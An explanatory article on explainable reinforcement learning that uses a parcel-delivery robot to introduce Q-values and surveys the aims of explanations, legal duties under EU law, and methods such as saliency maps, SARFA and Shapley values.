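# Goals of explainability research for reinforcement learning agents

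## What is a reinforcement learning agent, and why is it hard to explain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system, called an agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and faces a new situation, usually many times in a row. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, steer robots and cars, and propose medical treatments. An agent usually stores what it has learned in a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers people cannot interpret as reasons for the agent's actions. Explainable reinforcement learning is research on making the behaviour of these agents understandable to the engineers who build them and the people who have to work with them.

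### A robot at a junction

Suppose a robot in an office building carries parcels from the post room to an office. At one junction it must choose between a short corridor, which takes 10 steps, and a long one, which takes 18 but is always empty. On half of all trips, people are waiting for a lift at the mouth of the short corridor, and if the robot turns in there it bumps into one of them.

The *state* is where the robot is and what its sensors register at a given moment. An *action* is a move it can make, such as turning into the short corridor. The *reward* is a number the designers attach to each step; here the robot loses 1 point for every step and 20 for a collision, and gains 50 for a delivery. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one trip, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The states,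 actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process.

The robot's task is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards from the present moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Because the return depends partly on chance, the robot can only maximise its average return. The *Q-value* is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

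Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | state s, action a, then policy π]

The letter E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that may happen. At the junction the figures come out as follows.

| | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a trip without a collision (γ = 1) | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 18 = 32 |
| Return of a trip with a collision (γ = 1) | 40 − 20 = 20 | does not occur |
| Q-value with γ = 1 | 30 | 32 |
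| Q-value with γ = 0.9 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

With no discounting, the long corridor is slightly better. With γ = 0.9, the short one is better, because a delivery 18 steps away has lost most of its weight. The building is the same in both of the table's last two rows. So "it takes the long way because the short way is crowded" is at best part of an explanation, since a robot facing the same crowd with a different discount factor would take the short way.

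The robot does not start with this table. It has to estimate the Q-values from its own trips, and a standard method for this, Q-learning, corrects one estimate after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received, r, plus the best Q-value available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot values the short corridor at 40, turns in and hits somebody. The reward for that step is −21, and the best Q-value from the next position is 41 (nine more steps, then the delivery). These add up to 20, so with α = 0.1 the estimate drops from 40 to 38. After many trips, half of them with a collision, it hovers around 30.

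### Why a neural network policy is unreadable

For a robot that knows only its position, a table of Q-values is enough, and anyone can read it. With a camera, the robot can do better than either fixed choice by taking the short corridor when it is clear and the long one when people are waiting. The state is then an image of many thousands of pixels. No table can list every possible image, so engineers train a neural network that takes the image as input and computes a score for each action.

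An engineer can inspect every number in that network, but none of them stands for "crowd" or "corridor". Every number contributes to the scores through a long chain of additions and multiplications. The network may have learned to respond to people, or to something that usually accompanies people, and the scores at the junction look the same in both cases. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that engineers find it hard to verify or predict what such an agent will do in deployment, and therefore hard to know when to intervene.

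### How an agent differs from a classifier

Much of the research on explaining neural networks concerns classifiers, systems that put a label on a single input, such as "cat" on a photograph. Like a classifier, an agent's network can take in an image and output one choice. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers have for this reason carried several methods over from classifiers without much change. Such a method can mark the pixels that led the robot towards the long corridor. But according to Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, it doesn't explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent will deal with what follows.

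Much of the difficulty comes from the delay between an action and its consequences. The robot loses one point for turning into the long corridor, the same as for a clean turn into the short one, and the better route becomes clear only when the trip is over. A good explanation of the turn therefore has to refer to future events. It may also have to refer to past ones, which Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate with a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. To explain why it moved right, the agent would have to cite the blue key it collected some moves earlier.

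The agent's choices also affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's labels don't affect which photographs it receives. The robot learns about the short corridor only by driving into it. If its first few trips there end in collisions, its estimate may fall well below 32, and unless its designers make it try other actions now and then, it will never enter the corridor again or correct the mistake. It then takes detours because of a few unlucky trips during training, which no analysis of today's camera image can reveal.

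The robot also isn't given the right answer for each step. Photographs in a training set have labels, so a researcher can check whether a network picked the correct one and ask why. The robot receives only rewards, and a return of 32 at the end of a trip does not show which of the 18 moves mattered. Gajcin and Dusparic add that some explanation methods for classifiers use the training data, and an agent that learns from interaction has no natural equivalent. The rewards may also be wrong. They give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning, which is the right action according to the reward it was built to maximise.

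Finally, some behaviour is visible only across many episodes. A single trip down the long corridor is consistent with a policy that avoids people, a policy that avoids the short corridor after noon, and a policy that never uses the short corridor. Telling these policies apart requires comparing dozens of trips made under different conditions.

### One decision or the whole policy

People ask about agents at different scales. A receptionist may want to know why the robot took the long way at 12:40 today, which calls for a *local* explanation, an account of one decision. The building's safety officer wants to know under what conditions the robot will ever drive into a crowd, which calls for a *global* explanation, an account of the whole policy. Neither can replace the other, because a correct account of the 12:40 trip may not hold at 17:00, and a summary of the policy, as Milani and colleagues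 note, has to leave out detail to be readable.

There are also two ways to get an explanation. Engineers can explain the network after training, which is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Or they can give the robot an *interpretable policy*, one that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules: if the camera detects people by the lift, take the long corridor; otherwise take the short one. This list describes exactly how the robot chooses, because the robot acts by following it. But it doesn't explain why the long corridor is better when people are by the lift (32 points against 20). And if a list had thousands of rules, or its rules referred to single pixels, it might still be called interpretable, but people couldn't follow it.

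A common compromise between these two is to train a readable model to imitate the network and then study the imitation. Milani and colleagues stress that people are then reading an approximation, not the original policy. If the robot still runs the network, the imitation is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong about the network.

### Fidelity, and how a plausible account can be false

*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what actually determines the agent's behaviour. For an imitation model, researchers can measure part of it by counting how often the model picks the same action as the network, but the result depends heavily on which situations they test.

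Suppose the lamps in the short corridor have motion sensors, so they are on whenever people are waiting by the lift and off otherwise. During training, the network learned to respond to the light. An observer watches 100 trips, sees the robot take the long corridor on the 50 trips when people are present and the short one on the other 50, and concludes that it avoids people. This explanation fits all 100 trips, and avoiding people is what a sensible person would do in the robot's place.

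Then the lamps fail, and the robot drives into people standing in the dark by the lift. When an electrician leaves the lamps on overnight, it takes the long way round an empty corridor. In 20 trials with either people in the dark or lights on and nobody there, the explanation "it avoids people" would make the wrong prediction every time. It matched the robot's earlier behavior only because, in those situations, it made the same predictions as the true explanation.

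Gajcin and Dusparic describe a similar case from an experiment with agents that play Atari video games. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the screen that marked the move an expert would most likely make. The agent played well, and only an analysis of which parts of the image affected its choices revealed that it was relying on the added pixels.

False accounts of this kind are dangerous partly because they are convincing. Baier and colleagues observe that people readily attribute intentions to systems that act over time, and "it wanted to avoid the crowd" is the sort of explanation people give of one another. Some methods train a language system on explanations that humans wrote for the actions in question, which produces fluent reasons that need not have any connection to the agent's network. Milani and colleagues warn against rationalisations that are "plausible but not valid", since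 they may raise people's trust without justifying it. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence of its fidelity, and researchers have to test the two separately.

Fidelity is much easier to achieve when the agent plans with a model that its designers wrote down. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) considers an indoor robot with almost the same choice as the delivery robot, between a direct route and a slower one with fewer collisions and less driving through private areas. The robot's planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, so a program can compute what the rejected route would have gained and lost, for instance five minutes saved but 0.4 more expected collisions, and put these figures into a ready-made sentence. The explanation therefore uses the same quantities that decided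 the route. A network trained on the total reward combines time and collisions into one score per action, so it has no list of weighted terms from which to build such an explanation.

### Where the field came from

The earliest work explained planners of this sort. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to help power plant operators understand recommended actions in an emergency. A year later Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, wrote the value of a policy as a sum with one term per state, the expected number of visits to that state times the reward there. Their program selects the fewest terms needed to prove that the recommended action is better than every alternative, even if every omitted term takes its worst possible value. For a system that advised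 students on courses, one or two terms were always enough. The 37 students who tried it still asked for more information in 69% of their ratings, mostly because the model ignored their interests and career plans. An explanation can therefore describe a planner accurately and still leave out what matters to the user, because the planner does. Interest in learned policies grew after 2013, when researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks to play Atari games from the screen image. Milani and colleagues trace the surge to the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set out in 2017, which began with classifiers and later included reinforcement learning. By 2026 Saulières could review more than 250 papers, many of which still explain agents with methods designed for classifiers.

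## What are explanations of agents for, and how is the research sorted?

Suppose the robot that learned to respond to the lamps knocks over a visitor who is waiting in the dark by the lift. The visitor wants to know why it drove into her, and the receptionist wants to know when to stay out of its way. The developer wants to find the fault, and the safety officer wants to be sure that the accident can't happen again. The explanation "The robot responds to light, not to people" gives the developer what he or she needs, and the receptionist can learn from it to be careful when the lamps are off. But it doesn't show the safety officer whether the lamps are the only problem, and the visitor may reasonably object that knowing the cause doesn't justify the collision.

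### Seven aims

Authors usually name several purposes for explanations in the opening paragraphs of a paper. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, list diagnosing failures, keeping users' trust, satisfying regulations and keeping agents in line with society's goals. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, adds new insight, fairness and collaboration. The review argues that people need explanations because an agent learns to maximise its return, which leaves out problems that nobody managed to quantify, such as differences between the real building and the training building, and because nobody can check every situation in advance.

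The table below separates the purposes that call for different evidence. In the rows for finding faults and working together, the last column is based on tests that Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. In the other rows, it gives the simplest result that would show success.

| Aim | Audience | Question | What would count as success |
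|---|---|---|---|
| Justify a decision | The person affected, or a court or complaints body | Why did this happen to me? | The person can tell whether the decision rested on a mistake, and can contest it |
| Help users trust the agent to the right degree | Users and operators | When can I leave this to the agent? | Users accept its good decisions and override its bad ones |
| Find faults | Developers, accident investigators | Why did it do that, and when will it do it again? | People predict its next action or goal correctly, or name the change that would make it act differently |
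| Verify safety | Safety engineers, regulators | Can it ever do this? | A proof that it cannot, or a concrete case in which it does |
| Work alongside the agent | Human team-mates | What is it about to do, and what should I do? | The team scores higher, finishes sooner or gets in its own way less often |
| Train the agent better | Engineers | Which experiences or rewards should we change? | A higher return than the same training effort achieves without the explanation |
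| Discover knowledge | Scientists, doctors, expert players | What has it found out that we don't know? | An expert can state the finding and use it without the agent |

Explanations should help people trust an agent to the right degree. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people don't use a system they don't trust, and they treat transparency as a way to increase trust. More trust suits a manufacturer, but it helps the receptionist only if the robot deserves it. An explanation that wrongly convinced her that the robot avoids people would put her in danger. Gyevnar and Towers instead want explanations to teach people when to rely on an agent and when to contest its decisions.

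Finding faults and verifying safety require very different evidence, though papers often mention them together. One example is enough to establish a fault, but a safety guarantee has to cover every state the agent could reach. A developer who watches 20 well-chosen trips may spot the problem with the lamps, but those trips can't rule out other problems.

Training and discovery also look alike because people study the agent in both cases, to improve the agent in training and to improve themselves in discovery. Bekkemoen points out that engineers may build an agent for discovery without ever intending to let it make decisions.

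Gyevnar and Towers think that trying to make one explanation serve all these aims is counterproductive, because people have limited attention and different audiences need different information. They write that an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent will not help end users calibrate their trust. They don't test these claims, but their example supports them. In a small game world, an agent controls a soldier who protects a farmer from skeletons. If a person plays the farmer, the most useful message may be that the soldier is about to cross the bridge, because the farmer can then move closer. But a developer may test whether people understand the soldier by asking them to predict its next move, and then the explanation must not include the information the farmer needed.

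### Two shorter lists

The best-known shorter list comes from research on explaining AI in general. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, give four reasons to explain a system: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. Control covers both finding faults and verifying safety, and the other three reasons each match one row of the table. Working alongside an agent has no obvious place in this list, which is understandable because the list also had to fit classifiers, such as programs that label X-rays, and these don't work alongside their users. Trust would have to go under justification, although users often need to be warned against relying on an agent.

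Gyevnar and Towers divide the field by situation instead. *Debugging* covers checks before release and investigations after something has gone wrong. *Teaming* covers the time when the agent is in use, whether people supervise it, receive help from it or work next to it, and it includes trust and accountability. The visitor on the floor doesn't fit well under teaming because she was never part of the team. The division also leaves out training a better agent and learning from it, though Gyevnar and Towers present debugging and teaming as the two primary goals, not as a complete list. Their division has a practical advantage over Adadi and Berrada's four reasons because each half comes with experiments that could show whether an explanation worked.

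### What the law requires

Only some of these aims, mainly justification and human oversight, are supported by a legal duty. Papers on agents usually cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Puiutta and Veith quote its recital 71, which mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". A recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty. The binding text, in Article 15, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved when a system makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. Bekkemoen's summary of the regulation as a right to explanations of all automated decisions is therefore too broad.

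The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 86 applies when an organisation relies on such a system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and the person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation covers listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and emergency triage. Articles 13 and 14 require developers to make the system transparent enough for operators to interpret its output, and require that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and override it.

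These duties depend on what a system is used for, not how it learned. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall under Article 86. The delivery robot probably would not, and neither would many of the agents that researchers study. A dosing agent inside a medical device may count as high-risk, but by a route that Article 86 doesn't cover. For cars, the Act leaves most requirements to separate vehicle legislation. The Act also sets no measure of fidelity. A company could give someone a fluent account of a decision's main elements that doesn't match what the network computed, and that person couldn't easily tell.

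The Act originally set most of its high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the design requirements for the listed uses, including the transparency and oversight requirements, to December 2027 at the latest. Anyone who has to comply in late 2026 should check the current timetable rather than rely on the dates in the 2024 text.

### How the surveys sort the research

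Hardly any surveys sort methods by their aims, though authors readily state them. Most sort by what a method explains, how it does so, or both. Wells and Bednarz (2021) came close to sorting by aim. According to Bekkemoen, they sorted methods under five supposed aims, but only human collaboration and verification are really aims. The other three (visualisation, policy summaries and explanations that answer queries) are forms an explanation can take.

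Puiutta and Veith borrowed a scheme for classifiers that sorts methods by timing (readable from the start or post-hoc) and scope (local or global). Of the 15 methods they sorted, 12 were post-hoc, and three of those were both local and global. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, still presents the scheme as a commonly used taxonomy.

Milani and colleagues wanted categories that fit reinforcement learning better. *Feature importance* covers the parts of the current state that affected an action. *Learning process and MDP* covers the training experiences, or the elements of the Markov decision process such as the reward, that led to the agent's behaviour. *Policy level* covers long-term behaviour. They describe these categories as the central goals of explanations, but the categories separate explanations by what is explained and don't specify who needs the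 explanation or what for.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a program appears under feature importance, although it also accounts for long-term behaviour. They propose sorting methods by four components instead: the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also sort methods into four categories, based on whether they identify important features of the input, identify critical moments in a trajectory (the "state level"), identify influential training data, or make the model itself readable.

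Saulières classifies every method by what it explains and how. A method can explain the policy, a sequence of actions or a single action, using one of several techniques. The old distinction between readable and post-hoc explanations becomes part of the "how" category. Dorsch and Moll (2025) use a less common principle, separating constructive explanations, which state the agent's reasons, from supportive ones, which provide visual or textual cues and leave users to infer the reasons.

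Following one paper through five schemes shows how much its classification depends on the scheme. In *Graying the Black Box*, Zahavy and colleagues (2016) studied networks that had learned to play Atari games. They recorded a network's internal activity in many game situations and drew a two-dimensional map that placed situations with similar activity close together. They used hand-made labels, such as the agent's position on the screen, to identify clusters on the map. They concluded from how play moved between clusters that the network had learned to group situations in a hierarchy. They also computed saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence the network's choice.

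| Survey | Categories | Where the Atari study belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Timing and scope | Post-hoc and global |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance, learning process and MDP, policy level | Policy level for the clusters; feature importance for the saliency maps |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model, reward, state, task | Agent model, going by their definitions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feature, state, dataset, model | Feature level |
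| Saulières | What and how | Policy, by visual analysis; also action, by saliency maps |

One survey therefore classes the study as an explanation of the whole policy, another as an explanation of input features, and two more as both. Surveys sometimes contradict each other outright. PIRL, a method from 2018, trains a network and then searches for a short program that behaves like it. Puiutta and Veith class it as readable from the start, whereas Saulières classes it as an imitation of an unreadable policy. Both choices are defensible, because the classification depends on whether engineers use the program or the network to control the agent.

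### Where the work is concentrated

Saulières counted 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. Of the works on policies, 88 concern policies in a readable form, 49 make the decision process readable (for instance by describing states as objects and relations), 29 summarise the policy and 10 offer visual tools. Of the works on actions, 54 identify the features that influenced a choice, and 31 describe the action's expected consequences.

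The figure for policies overstates how much work has aimed to explain them. Saulières notes, group by group, that some of the works had other purposes, such as better performance or generalisation, and happen to produce something people can read. These works total 30, and excluding them would leave 146.

Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys, including an earlier version of Saulières's survey and a later version of Milani and colleagues' survey, and found a similar pattern with two more targets.

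| Target | Question | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the agent make decisions in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why did it take this action? | 105 |
| Learning | How did the policy come to be the way it is? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which moments in this episode decided the outcome? | 11 |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 |

The surveys list only 3 works on objectives, partly because of how they sort papers. Only one of the three surveys, by Vouros (2022), has a category for objectives, so the other two put such papers elsewhere. Saulières lists 10 works that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects from it, most of which split the reward into parts such as time and collisions. These works also reveal much about the agent's objectives, but they count as works on actions. Sorting is less likely to explain the shortage of work on trajectories, because Saulières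 looked for such work and found only 13 examples. Saulières thinks the shortage probably comes from the influence of research on classifiers, which have no equivalent of a trajectory and whose explanation methods mostly cover either one decision or the whole model.

Little of this research helps an accident investigator, who has to find out which earlier moment in the trip made the final collision by the lift likely. An engineer choosing between two versions of an agent has even less to use, since Saulières found only two works that compare policies. Anyone who suspects that the reward itself is wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust, needs to know what the agent is pursuing. Few works address this, even counting those that split up the reward.

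Patterns that recur across many episodes fall between explanations of single choices and explanations of whole policies. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that performs well, except that it answers 10% of requests with *The Final Countdown*. Nothing is wrong with the song, so explaining any single choice would not reveal the problem. The pattern would also be hard to spot in an explanation of the whole policy, which would cover everything else the service does. The researchers propose explaining such a pattern directly, once someone has expressed it as a number.

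### Should the field sort by aim instead?

Sorting by aim would help people who come to the research with a problem. A safety officer looking through 88 works on readable policies can't tell from that heading which of them have helped anyone rule out a collision. Sorting by aim would also make missing evidence easier to notice. Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field tested their method with people, and an untested method looks much weaker under "helps users trust the agent to the right degree" than under "saliency maps". Sorting by target can also hide a difference in audience. Cheng and colleagues put the Atari clusters in the same category as saliency maps, but note that the clusters may mean little to people without a background in machine learning.

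Surveys nevertheless have good reasons to avoid sorting papers by aim. One method can serve several aims. A short decision tree may justify a decision to a patient, let an engineer check every branch and show a doctor a rule nobody had thought of, so it would appear in three places. Existing schemes also file papers twice, so this objection isn't decisive. A more serious problem is that stated aims are unreliable. If introductions routinely list trust, safety, regulation and debugging together, sorting papers by these aims would mostly record what researchers hoped for. It is easier to check what a method explains, and researchers can compare two methods only if both explain the same thing. Rachum and colleagues complain that even what a method explains is often unclear, because researchers propose methods without defining what they are meant to explain.

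It seems best to sort methods by target and experiments by aim. An investigator and a new operator can use the same program to pick out the critical moments of a trip, but a study in which it helped investigators find faults is no evidence that it helps operators know when to intervene. Bekkemoen partly accounts for aims by linking each group of methods to the questions it can answer. For example, a readable imitation of a policy can answer why the agent took a particular action, unlike a summary of selected trips. Still, people with different aims may ask the same question, as when the visitor and the developer both want to know why the robot turned into the dark corridor. An explanation based on the lamps is enough for the developer, but the visitor will also want to know why nobody tested the robot with the lights off.

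## Why did the agent choose this action?

The question of why the robot took the long corridor at 12:40 has more than one correct answer. An engineer could name the decisive part of the camera image, or the collisions the robot expected to avoid. The table shows the answers five methods might produce for the robot that learned to respond to the lamps.

| Method | What engineers need | Possible answer at the junction |
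|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The image and the network's scores | The pixels around the lamps affected the choice most |
| Shapley values | A list of input features, and records of the states the robot visits | The light sensor accounts for most of the preference for the long corridor |
| Reward decomposition | A reward split into parts before training | The long corridor costs 8 more steps but avoids an expected 10 points of collisions |
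| Counterfactual state | A simulator or a large set of recorded states | With the lamps off, the robot would have taken the short corridor |
| Causal model | Named variables and many recorded trips | Light in the short corridor makes the robot take the long one, which reduces collisions |

### Saliency maps

Early saliency maps for agents relied on gradients, which measure how much the network's output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to read, because a gradient can single out changes to the image that make no physical sense. They blurred small areas instead:

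1. Feed the network the current frame (80 × 80 pixels) and record its score for each action.
2. Pick a point and blend the frame with a blurred copy of itself, so that the blur is strongest at that point and fades out around it.
3. Feed the network the altered frame and compute S = ½ · Σ (score before − score after)², summing over the actions.
4. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, then colour the frame according to S.

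Suppose the robot's network scores the short corridor at 1.0 and the long one at 3.0. Blurring the lamps changes the scores to 2.5 and 1.5, so S = ½ · (1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.25. Blurring the people by the lift changes each score by only 0.1, so S = 0.01. The map would colour the lamps and leave the people unmarked. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring over covering an area with a grey square because a square adds new edges, which the network may respond to.

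Their maps changed how they understood an agent that won more than 95% of its games of Pong, a simple table-tennis game. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the map marked the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball, so they concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. That is plausible, though testing the agent against a different opponent would give much stronger evidence. In Ms. Pac-Man, they inspected the reward after seeing that the maps left the ghosts unmarked, and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

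The best evidence for the method is the experiment with added pixels that marked an expert's move, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They trained control agents on frames where the added pixels were random, and the two groups' maps differed clearly in all three games.

However, the formula is flawed because it counts changes in the scores of all actions, including those the agent rejected. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in this plan, but removing it from the board makes every White move worse, so the older methods mark it as important.

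Their replacement, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts from the Q-values and turns them into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â is

P(â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

The drop in this share after the change, Δp, shows whether the change affected the chosen action relative to the others. SARFA also measures how far the change reshuffled the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, as a divergence D that is 0 if nothing moved. It converts D into K = 1/(1 + D) and combines the two:

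S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low. In the next table, the robot's scores are the Q-values, and blurring a wall clock raises both by 2.

| Blurred area | Short | Long | Share of the long corridor | Blur score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.88 | | |
| Lamps | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 2.25 | 0.76 |
| People | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
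| Wall clock | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.88 | 4.00 | 0 |

The older formula ranks the clock above the lamps, even though the clock does not affect which corridor the robot prefers. K is 1 throughout because the robot has only one alternative to its chosen action, so its preferences among alternatives cannot change. If it had more actions and blurring the lamps had strongly changed those preferences (D = 3), the lamps' score would fall from 0.76 to 0.35.

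On 100 chess puzzles, SARFA was better than the older methods at picking out the pieces that three expert players had marked as important. This shows that its maps resemble human reasoning about chess, but not that they accurately reflect how the program chooses its moves. SARFA also needs a Q-value for every action, and many agents don't compute Q-values.

### Claims drawn from saliency maps

A saliency map shows where a change to the image affects the network. Researchers usually want to say more, for example that an agent recognises tunnels or avoids enemies. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence, and for one of those the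 evidence was saliency maps from more runs. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind. Blurring produces images that the game could never show, so they changed the game instead, using a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move any object. They trained one agent for each of two games and computed saliency maps in three ways: from gradients, by blurring and by masking whole objects.

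In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players cut a tunnel so that the ball can bounce above the wall, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But the tunnel became less salient when researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

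The next claim was that an agent playing the maze game Amidar might use the displayed score to keep track of its place in a memorised route, since the score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

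The researchers also tested whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they came closer, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a clear link, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency. When the researchers instead moved the enemies, that enemy's correlation shrank to −0.03, and no other enemy's correlation was significant.

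"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" rather than an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but someone then has to state it in falsifiable form and test it by changing the situation.

These results are stronger evidence against the claims than against the maps. The network may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, in which case the Breakout maps were accurate and the claim that "it aims at tunnels" was wrong. In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with it changed the agent's results, but they couldn't show what the agent used the score for. Two agents are also too few to establish how often such claims fail.

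Huber, Limmer and André (2021) separately tested whether the maps themselves are accurate in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, which covered five methods and four games. They replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the last layer, which produces the scores. A faithful map should change a great deal, because the network no longer computes the same thing. The maps made with Greydanus's formula depended only weakly on the last layer. The dependence became far stronger when Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's score. This result supports Puri's criticism and shows that a small change to the formula repairs the method.

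In another test, the researchers started from a fully obscured image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If a map is right, the network's score for its original choice should recover quickly. SARFA best identified what made the chosen action better than the alternatives, while a simpler method that covers patches of the image best identified what made the situation good or bad overall. But the results depended heavily on how they obscured the image. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.06 for a random map. When the hidden pixels were random noise, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. Building SARFA's maps with noise fixed this, but its scores on black images then fell to about the level of a random map.

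No method did well on every measure, even after researchers searched thousands of settings for ones that would. A saliency map therefore shows how the network responds to one way of removing information. A suspicion that the lamps influence the robot's actions still needs to be tested by switching them off and watching what it does.

### Shapley values

Removing one thing at a time can also miss causes when each is enough on its own to produce the action. Suppose the network sends the robot the long way if it detects either light or people, and both are in view. Blurring only the lamps or only the people wouldn't change the route, so a saliency map made this way would mark neither.

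Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, measure each feature's contribution by considering every combination of features. Suppose a robot earns 0 points with neither a light sensor nor a clock, 4 with only the sensor, 2 with only the clock and 10 with both. The contribution of each depends on which one the robot gets first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
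|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 6 for A and 4 for B, and they add up to the full 10. For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C of features without i, and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never makes a difference gets none, and when two games are combined, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

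For agents, the difficulty is deciding what v should measure and what it means for a feature to be unknown. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier studies had mostly used a standard software package that treats features as independent. In the robot's building, this means evaluating the network on crowds in the dark, which never occurred in training. Beechey and colleagues instead average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that share the known features.

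They also showed that studies had confused different questions. Suppose an agent reaches a junction where the left and right turns are equally good, and it turns left only if it sees a road sign. The sign gets a large Shapley value for the agent's *behaviour* but zero for its *performance*, since the agent would do just as well without it. Shapley values for the agent's predicted return answer a third question. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 on every board. All nine squares then get a value of 0, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block.

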